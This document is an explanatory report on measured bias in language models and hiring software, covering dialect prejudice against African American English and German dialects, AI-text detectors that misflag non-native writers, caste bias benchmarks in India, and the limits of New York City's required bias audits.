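| Conviction, GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Death sentence, all models tested | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Death sentence, GPT-4 | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Low IQ, all models tested | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| Low IQ, GPT-4 | 94.5% | 83.0% |

These averages combine both sets of tweets. With paired tweets alone, the conviction rates were 67.6% and 59.1%, so a difference in topics cannot explain the gap. However, the largest GPT-2 model convicted both groups equally often, and the smaller RoBERTa model chose the death penalty more often for speakers of standard English.

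The size of the gap between dialects is more informative than the conviction rates, because the experiment counted only which of two words was more probable. A tweet about bad dreams is no evidence of a crime, and GPT-4 would not necessarily convict half of all defendants if it could answer freely.

### Open praise and hidden prejudice

The researchers also asked the models directly about Black people. The five traits that GPT-4 associated most strongly with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The five it associated most strongly with speakers of AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". An auditor who tested GPT-4 only by naming racial groups would have found positive associations and might have cleared the model of bias.

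Hofmann and colleagues compared these lists with the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked traits from a list to describe ethnic groups. The models' hidden associations most closely resembled the answers from 1933 and were more negative than any that the human studies had recorded. The comparison is not exact, because the people in those studies responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to a dialect. People also judge the dialect harshly. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners who heard a Black speaker give an alibi judged the speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

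To see what preference training changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. GPT-3.5's stated attitudes were far more favourable, averaging 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. Its hidden attitudes averaged −1.03, compared with −1.15 for GPT-3, a difference that could be due to chance. Preference training therefore widened the gap between stated and hidden attitudes by improving the stated ones. This result comes from a single pair of models.

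Larger models predicted AAE text better and their stated attitudes were more favourable, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know to look for it, but miss prejudice about dialect because few people recognise it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the GPT-3.5 result.

### Dialect, class and informal writing

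A model might be biased against any dialect associated with poor people, or any writing that looks careless, rather than African American English in particular. Hofmann and colleagues checked for this by measuring how strongly other kinds of text evoked the 1933 stereotypes of African Americans. A score of zero means that the text evoked them no more strongly than standard English did. Rows within a group can be compared, but scores from different groups came from different kinds of text.

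| Group | Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | AAE | 0.097 |
| Tweets | Standard English with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories | AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories | Indian English | 0.006 |
| Single features | "finna", as in "she finna help" | 0.070 |
| Single features | "fixin to", its Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| Single features | "he am going", an invented error | −0.005 |

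Appalachian English comes from a mountain region of the eastern United States whose people also face stereotypes of low intelligence. It had about half the effect of AAE, which suggests that prejudice about class or region explains only part of the result. The average effect of Indian English was not significantly different from zero, but in RoBERTa it was nearly as large as that of AAE (0.046 against 0.053).

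Random errors also had about half the effect of AAE, even though they made the text much harder for the models to predict. The models' difficulty with AAE therefore cannot explain the prejudice, but some of the prejudice may apply to anyone whose writing looks wrong. Hofmann and colleagues point out that random errors sometimes reproduce real features of AAE, such as a missing "is", which makes this control hard to interpret.

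Informality is also hard to separate from dialect. The researchers compared "finna" with "gonna", which is also informal, so informality alone probably doesn't explain that result. But writing "chattin" for "chatting" also evoked the stereotypes, and people of many backgrounds drop the "g" in casual messages. All of these controls used GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so they don't show which features of the text affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

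Another objection is that the prompts were artificial. The pattern held across several wordings of each question, so a quirk of one phrase is unlikely to have caused it. Varying the wording does not address the objection that nobody sentences a defendant on the basis of a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the tasks, which involved no real employer or court. They give recruitment software that examines applicants' social media posts as an example of a realistic risk. The effect may rarely arise with CVs, which most people write in standard English.

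### Tests of newer models and other dialects

GPT-4 and the older models are now outdated, but the method works on any model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

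They report the differences as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the effects were mostly small to moderate. For how articulate the writer seemed, d was between 0.59 and 0.69. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.6 would mean the standard version scored higher in about 73% of pairs. For determination, the effect was close to zero in all three models.

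The largest effects concerned articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe writing more than character. The researchers also asked the models to rate the tweets, not the people who wrote them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for standard English as better writing. That is still a prejudice about dialect, but a milder one than a belief that speakers of African American English are lazy.

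The bias generally grew when the models processed both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by an average of 52%, although other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. This matters for hiring because employers want to rank applicants against one another, and a model that passes a test on single texts could still favour one dialect when choosing between applicants.

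Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give the AAE version of a tweet the same score it had given the standard version. The results were mixed for single tweets. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the result depended on the wording of the instruction.

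#### German dialects

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects and their standard German translations. Germans have historically associated these dialects with rural life and peasants, so the study examines bias based on a stereotype about class and region rather than race.

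In one task, the models had to recommend one writer for each of two jobs, such as psychiatrist and farmworker. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education in more than 95% of its decisions. Only three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of cue in these decision tasks showed no significant bias. In a separate task, where models matched adjectives to writers, seven of 120 combinations showed no significant bias, and six of those concerned friendliness, the only positive stereotype in the study.

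These scores look more extreme than the American ones partly because the models had to choose. A model with a very slight preference will make the same choice almost every time, so its score will be close to the maximum. The score therefore measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. As in the American study, random errors in standard German generally produced less bias than real dialect.

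Both newer studies found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and both contrast this with the positive stated attitudes that Hofmann and colleagues found. The results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named Black people, while the later researchers named a dialect. Preference training that discourages insults to a racial group may not reduce the bias triggered by a label such as "Bavarian dialect". An auditor would need to test a model's responses to the name of the group, the name of the dialect and the dialect itself.

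#### Tests that found little or no penalty

A model can be biased against a person and still answer that person's questions well. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia, giving the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The models' answers to the dialect prompts were slightly closer to the original text than their answers to the standard English prompts, and they almost never refused the dialect prompts. But they refused more often when the user said he was a Black man.

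The dialect prompts also produced more negative content, especially about politics and religion, so the prompts may have bypassed some of the models' safety training. The researchers wrote the prompts with the help of a language model and put only the instruction in dialect, so a native speaker's questions might produce different results.

Results for spoken accents are mixed. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested models that respond to speech, and 88% of its comparisons of how respectful the replies were ended in a tie. In one ranking, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. But Eastern European accents lost to every other accent in head-to-head comparisons, and in one model the helpfulness scores of the best- and worst-treated accents differed by 0.59 points. Another language model judged the replies, so the test could have missed prejudices that the judge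 shared with the models being tested.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Their results show that the bias persisted in models released after GPT-4, but they do not give a rate of bias for any current product.

### Detectors that mistake plain English for AI

Language models can also harm people whose English differs from that of most training text without judging their character at all. Schools and publishers use detectors to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it:

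perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives every word 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. AI systems tend to choose probable words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. But someone writing in a second language may also use common words and phrases, because those are the ones they know.

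In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven popular detectors of AI-generated text on essays written by people. They used 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, according to Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*.

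Using several detectors would not have solved the problem. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, because adults wrote one set for an exam and children wrote the other for school. The researchers therefore changed only the vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their word choices more like a native speaker's, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary. This is good evidence that plain vocabulary caused many of the errors. It also means that the detectors were less likely to flag a student who had used AI to polish an essay than one who had written every word.

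The detectors were also unreliable at identifying AI-written text. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write college admission essays and then revise them in more literary language. Detection rates, which had been as high as 100%, fell to 13% or less.

These results are for detectors from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. A developer might reduce the bias by tuning a detector on essays that non-native speakers wrote without AI. A school that buys a general-purpose detector would still have to check it on essays that it knows its own students wrote themselves.

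## Caste in India and other divisions that bias tests leave out

Researchers could measure prejudice against African American English because they knew in advance which two kinds of text to compare. A bias test covers only the groups it lists, and most published tests list groups prominent in American law and politics, chiefly those defined by race and gender. Few include caste, one of the deepest divisions in India, which is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models.

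### What caste is and what reveals it

Caste is a system of inherited rank in South Asia, and each caste has traditional occupations. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, describe four classical ranks: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Each contains many smaller castes. Dalits, whom others long called "untouchables", and Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, are outside and below all four ranks. Indian law bans untouchability, but discrimination persists in education, work and public life. In a 2012 national survey, only about 5% of marriages were between people of different castes.

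People can often guess a stranger's caste. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, list surname, occupation, neighbourhood and language among the clues. Work such as butchery or removing human waste by hand can indicate caste, and so can spending on beef or pork. Any of these could act as a proxy for caste in a model whose data has no caste column. An Indian postcode may reveal less than a ZIP code does in a segregated American city, because slums and expensive houses often share the same postcode.

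### How a test by race can miss caste

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 1,000 white applicants and 1,000 applicants of Indian descent, whom its records list as Asian. Of the Indian applicants, 800 come from higher castes and 200 are Dalits.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Asian, all | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Higher-caste | 800 | 240 | 30% |
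| Dalit | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The impact ratio between the Asian and white groups is 1, a perfect result, but between Dalit and higher-caste applicants it is 0.33, far below the American guideline of 0.8. The first calculation is correct. The employer would need to know the applicants' castes to do the second, and it may have no lawful or safe way to ask.

### The argument from interviews in India

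Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and studied AI projects and policies in India. They argue that adding caste to an American bias test would not be enough, because such tests rely on data and institutions that India may lack.

Whole communities can be missing from the data. At the time of the study, about half of Indians had no internet access, and most of them were women, rural people and Adivasis. The data can also be wrong about the people it includes. Many women borrow a phone, so one account can combine several people's behaviour, and the male head of a household may answer a survey on a woman's behalf. Lending apps judged applicants by this kind of phone data. Popular ones took daily calls to parents and more than 58 contacts as a sign of good credit.

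Data can also reflect who reports. Interviewees worried that middle-class users of women's safety apps marked Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could send more police there. Using Indian data does not necessarily remove bias. One company retrained a Western face recognition system on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Police stations in eight states used the retrained system.

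Researchers adapted many fairness measures from American civil rights law, and American auditors can draw on census data about names, journalists who investigate software, and public records. Sambasivan and colleagues found no comparable large collection of Indian names for fairness tests. Official caste data may remain hard to use even after India's next census, which will record caste in an open-ended form. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, Nair (2026) reports that a member of a panel on disadvantaged castes warned that the answers could be unusable. Officials have no legal authority to merge different entries for the same caste afterwards.

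Some American measures also fit poorly with India's main legal remedy for caste inequality, which is reservations. These are quotas, allowed by the constitution, for disadvantaged groups in areas such as university admissions. Suppose a college has 100 places, reserves 15 for Dalits, and receives applications from 100 Dalits and 900 others. If Dalits take only the reserved places, their selection rate is 15%, compared with 9.4% for everyone else. An American auditor would read the resulting impact ratio of 0.63 as evidence of adverse impact on the other applicants, although in India it is the intended result of a lawful policy.

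The interviews are good evidence of how systems can fail, but not of how often they do, because the researchers deliberately chose experts who worked on injustice and did not measure any system's error rates. Later researchers began to take measurements, mostly of language models.

### Testing models with pairs of sentences

*Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first such tests. Its stereotypes come from research on caste, collections of hate speech and the lead author's own knowledge of India. Three professors in India who study caste or religion reviewed the sentences. The final set has 106 examples about caste and 123 about religion, each with two versions that differ only in the group named, such as "The respected man is Brahmin" and "The respected man is Dalit".

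A model might prefer the first version simply because "Brahmin" is the more common word in its training text. For most of the text-generating models, the researchers therefore subtracted the word's own probability:

score = ln P(sentence) − ln P(group word)

They calculated this for both versions and counted how often each scored higher. For Meta's Llama 2, the Brahmin version of this example scored 4.34 higher, making it about 77 times as likely as the Dalit version after the correction (e^4.34 ≈ 77). OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers asked the model three times to choose between the two words and took the majority answer.

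The table shows how often some of the models preferred the stereotype. A model with no overall preference would score 50%. The race and gender sentences came from CrowS-Pairs, an American test.

| Model | Caste | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 61.7% | 50.9% |
| GPT-2 | 62.3% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 61.3% | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.6% | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.6% | 63.5% | 68.6% |

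GPT-3.5 had almost no measured gender bias on the American sentences but chose the caste stereotype four times out of five. An auditor who ran only the gender test would have missed the caste bias.

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that bias was consistently stronger on Indian topics, but their figures for caste are mixed. The ten models averaged about 61% for caste, 59% for gender and 55% for race, and four of them scored lower on caste than on either American topic. With only 106 sentences, a model with no preference could easily score from 40% to 60% by chance, so the Mistral and Llama 2 results are weak evidence of caste bias. Different people wrote the Indian and American sentences, so one set may contain cruder stereotypes than the other.

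### OpenAI's later models

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (October 2025) used sentences from the same test and found that GPT-5 chose the stereotype in 80 of 105 (76%). The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of them, while GPT-5 almost never refused. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who was clever. Across thousands of prompts, surnames such as Sharma and Iyer ranked highest for engineers and professors.

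The magazine also tested Sora, OpenAI's image and video generator. The prompt "a Dalit job" produced images of dark-skinned men in stained clothes, holding brooms or standing in manholes. The prompt "a Dalit behavior" sometimes produced pictures of dalmatians, which suggests that the system confused the two words. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the findings and pointed to its published information on Sora.

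A refusal is hard to score because it avoids a stereotype but can also hide the associations the test is meant to detect. *IndiCASA* (2025), another Indian test, found that Google's Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. Such a model might still respond to a surname or a custom.

### Customs instead of caste names

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of groups with characteristics that suggest them, such as wearing a *janeu*, a sacred thread that signals a Brahmin man. They took 140 candidate clues from a database of everyday associations and asked people which group each one suggested. Ten annotators in India judged the caste clues. The researchers kept only the clues on which annotators substantially agreed, which left 60 across six kinds of identity and none for race.

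The models then answered questions about two people, such as which one was the criminal. In the most useful questions the text gave no evidence either way, so the right answer was "unknown". The bias score was

S = (1 − A) × (2c − 1)

where A is the share of "unknown" answers and c is the share of the other answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 30 times in 100, and 56 of its other 70 answers fit the stereotype. Then c is 0.8 and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A score of 0 means no consistent lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means the model chose it every time.

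Eight models with published weights had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for social class, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. When the researchers replaced the clues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the format of the questions does not explain the bias.

Some models were biased even when the question named the caste. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 on those questions, while the eight models averaged only 0.05 across all kinds of identity. This differs from the American results on race, where models praised Black people when researchers named the group and showed prejudice only in response to the dialect. Developers may have given caste less attention than other identities when they trained models to avoid stereotypes, though the study did not examine their training.

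Telling the models to be fair and showing them five worked examples reduced the average score for caste clues to 0.23, compared with 0.04 or less for class, region and religion. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste. Without these instructions and examples, two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.23 and 0.15 on caste clues, but these results come from a much smaller sample, and both models are cheaper than their makers' best.

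### Ratings of marriage partners

Naik and colleagues tested five models on judging marriage matches, where families openly consider caste. They took 200 anonymised profiles from Shaadi.com, a large Indian matchmaking site, and made 25 versions of each, one for every combination of five castes and five income levels. The models rated the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The prompt asked for the view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

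The models rated matches within a caste highest, by up to about 30%. Ratings for matches between castes generally fell as the distance in rank grew, with an extra penalty for Dalits. GPT-5-nano, answering as a Dalit man, gave Shudra women an average of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the steepest differences between castes, while a small Qwen model rated all castes much alike. BharatGPT, which its developers tuned for Indian languages and culture, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

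These ratings do not prove that the models favour caste barriers. The prompt asked partly how relatives would react, and in a society where few people marry across caste lines, a low rating for social acceptance may be an accurate forecast. The harm would come if a matchmaking site used that forecast to decide whose profile a user sees, because it would then apply the average family's prejudice even to users whose own families would not object. An accurate prediction can be the wrong basis for a decision, as it was in the American health program that predicted cost.

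### More groups and more languages

Most tests for caste bias compare only a few broad groups. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers 85: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. Annotators from across India compiled stereotypes from their own experience, and five sociologists reviewed them. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write 20,000 scenarios, which people then checked. In one, a review board must choose between scholarship candidates from two groups, with nothing in the text to favour either.

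The researchers ranked the groups with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each choice counts as a match, and the group the model picks gains points from the other. They kept separate ratings for good and bad scenarios because a model might pick a familiar group more often in both. Bias against a group is negative if the model associates it more with bad scenarios than with good ones. The 14 models consistently showed negative bias against marginalised groups, including Dalits, and asking them to explain their choices did not always reduce it.

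Groups can also be missing from what a model writes. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as Indian weddings, then compared the characters with census figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population, even when the prompt encouraged diversity. Testing each story for insults would not detect this bias.

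Results also depend on the language of the test. *BharatBBQ* (2025), which adapts an American question-answering test to India in eight languages, found significantly more bias in Indian languages than in English. But *AmchiBias* (2026), a test for the state of Goa, found more caste bias in English than in Konkani, the local language. The five models it tested preferred caste stereotypes in 54% to 67% of English sentence pairs, while three models built for Indian languages scored between 44% and 52% in Konkani. One possible reason is that Konkani speakers have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which may be rare in the training text. A score near 50% can therefore mean that a model is unbiased or that it barely understands the words.

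### Comparing models with value surveys

Researchers have also measured whose opinions a model's answers resemble. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, the model came closer to that country's results, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

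In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The values in the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories.

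These comparisons are useful for judging a model's advice on family, religion or politics, where it may present one country's opinion as common sense. They are much less useful for judging its decisions, because a model can answer questions about equality as most Americans would and still rate people with Dalit surnames lower.

A model that matches a country's average opinion can still be unfair to some people there. Suppose 70% of non-Dalits and 20% of Dalits agree with a statement, and Dalits are 17% of the population, so the national figure is 61.5%. A model that matches this figure exactly is 8.5 points from the majority's view and 41.5 points from the Dalits'. On some questions, matching the average also means reproducing prejudice. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, more than 60% of Indian adults said it was very important to stop people in their community from marrying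 into another caste, so a model could move closer to Indian public opinion by becoming more hostile to inter-caste marriages.

### Whether fairness needs universal measures

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, argue that fairness tests present Western values as universal. Testers often treat the majority group's results as normal and everyone else's as a deviation, and their datasets leave out communities that pass on knowledge orally. Transparency, which auditors usually regard as good, can conflict with a community's wish to keep some of its knowledge private. Barcomb and colleagues want affected communities to help define fairness and to be able to refuse an automated system. Their article proposes a research agenda and contains no experiment showing that tests made this way find more bias.

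The opposing view is that without shared measures, a buyer cannot compare two products and a developer can choose whichever definition of fairness its product meets. Common standards can also protect minorities from others in their own community. For example, if a matchmaking company let its customers define fairness, many might want caste to count. BharatGPT's ratings show that building a model for a particular country does not by itself protect that country's lowest-ranked groups. Barcomb and colleagues accept that communities' values can conflict and want testers to examine those conflicts openly, but this does not settle whose view should prevail.

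The two sides are closer on method than this suggests, because local experts can supply the groups, words and clues for a shared test. Vedula and colleagues took their question format and scoring from an American test, and people in India validated the caste clues. The same formula let them compare caste with age or religion. Sambasivan and colleagues likewise want global approaches that reflect local needs. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for a continental safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages.

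Agreeing on what counts as a fair result is harder. Two auditors could calculate the same selection rates for the Indian college and still disagree about whether it should change its admissions, because one expects equal rates and the other expects the college to make up for past exclusion. Better caste data would make their figures more accurate but would not resolve their disagreement about the purpose of the quota.

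## Hiring software and the limits of a required bias audit

American employment law starts from a comparison of groups' selection rates. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring some employers to publish this comparison for their hiring software. A tool can do well on the published figures and still disadvantage a group in particular jobs. Researchers showed this in 2026 using the records of a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers.

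### How screening software ranks applicants

Some hiring products compare the words in a CV with the words in a job advertisement. Others predict how well an applicant will do, which requires examples of success. An employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have performed, so developers usually train the software to treat the people it interviewed, hired or promoted as successes. Those decisions reflect the recruiters' preferences as well as the applicants' ability. Amazon began building such a program in 2014 and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and that Amazon had abandoned it.

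*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics assessed job applicants using online games instead of CVs. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

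Recruiters chose the current employees, so the labels here also came from past hiring decisions. Suppose a bank's analysts come mostly from one community, whose members tend to play the games cautiously. The model will then score cautious players higher, whether or not caution makes anyone a better analyst. The company that built the models knew of this risk and tried to remove bias from each one.

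### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to make or "substantially assist" hiring or promotion decisions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that definition.

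The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

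The usual benchmark of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and investigators also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6 and the difference is 2.9 standard errors, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If it selects 10 of 20 and 6 of 20, the ratio is the same but the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The rule is also lenient when nearly everyone is selected. Selection rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

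Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap among the top candidates, whom an employer interviews. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second reach the top tenth, a ratio of 0.70. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would still publish the ratio of 0.85.

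#### Compliance and enforcement

Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that posts nothing may have no such tool or may have decided that the law's definition does not cover its tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that almost all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring software in general, since an employer with a bad result has reason to withhold the audit or drop the tool.

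The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but in practice it has waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints is a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because rejected applicants seldom know what the software did, let alone how it treated other people.

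### How pooled results can hide bias

An employer may rely on a vendor-commissioned audit that used data from several employers. Combining results across jobs can let the software pass even if it is biased in some of those jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job Y | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 2.5 |
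| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) | 0.92 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, against Black applicants in job X and against white applicants in job Y, where the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.4. The pooled ratio of 0.92 passes, but favoring Black applicants in job Y doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted job X.

Pooling jobs can mislead even when every job is biased against the same group. Suppose one job selects 20% of white and 12% of Black applicants, and another selects 80% and 48%, so the Black selection rate is 0.6 times the white rate in each. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 32% for white applicants and 40.8% for Black applicants. The audit would report adverse impact against white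 applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York's guidance does not address the difference, and its worked example appears to merge data across jobs and even employers.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research. Its own researchers had earlier pooled all the applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

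| Group | Overall selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. Even grouping positions into broad occupations, such as management or sales, hid nearly all of the problem.

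The affected positions were popular, and 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to them. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, points out that many of these applications succeeded, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of Black applicants suffered discrimination. A better measure of the loss is the number of additional applications the software would have recommended at the favoured group's rate, which is 11,513 for Black applicants, or about 7% of all their applications, and 29,320 for Asian applicants.

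These results are strong evidence that pooled audits can miss adverse impact, but they do not establish that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked better employees or whether a fairer model would have done as well. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the American rule and racial categories may not apply, and London was the most common city. The records end in 2022. CV-reading software may also behave differently.

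*Applied and Filtered*, a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar pattern for women. They were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, but their impact ratios were 0.79 for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in full-time jobs. These gaps arose from several steps, including the keywords that staff chose, the platform's filters and the employers' choices, so an auditor who tested only the software would have missed some of the causes.

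### One model and many employers

When five employers screen applicants independently, an applicant with a 40% chance of rejection at each has about a 1% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same model with the same threshold, that chance is 40%, because the model gives the same answer every time. Researchers call this dependence on one supplier an algorithmic monoculture.

In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one employer. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, but different models also tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among applicants to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, those shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's gameplay for 330 days and reused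 it, so one poor session could affect a person's applications for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions. Applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

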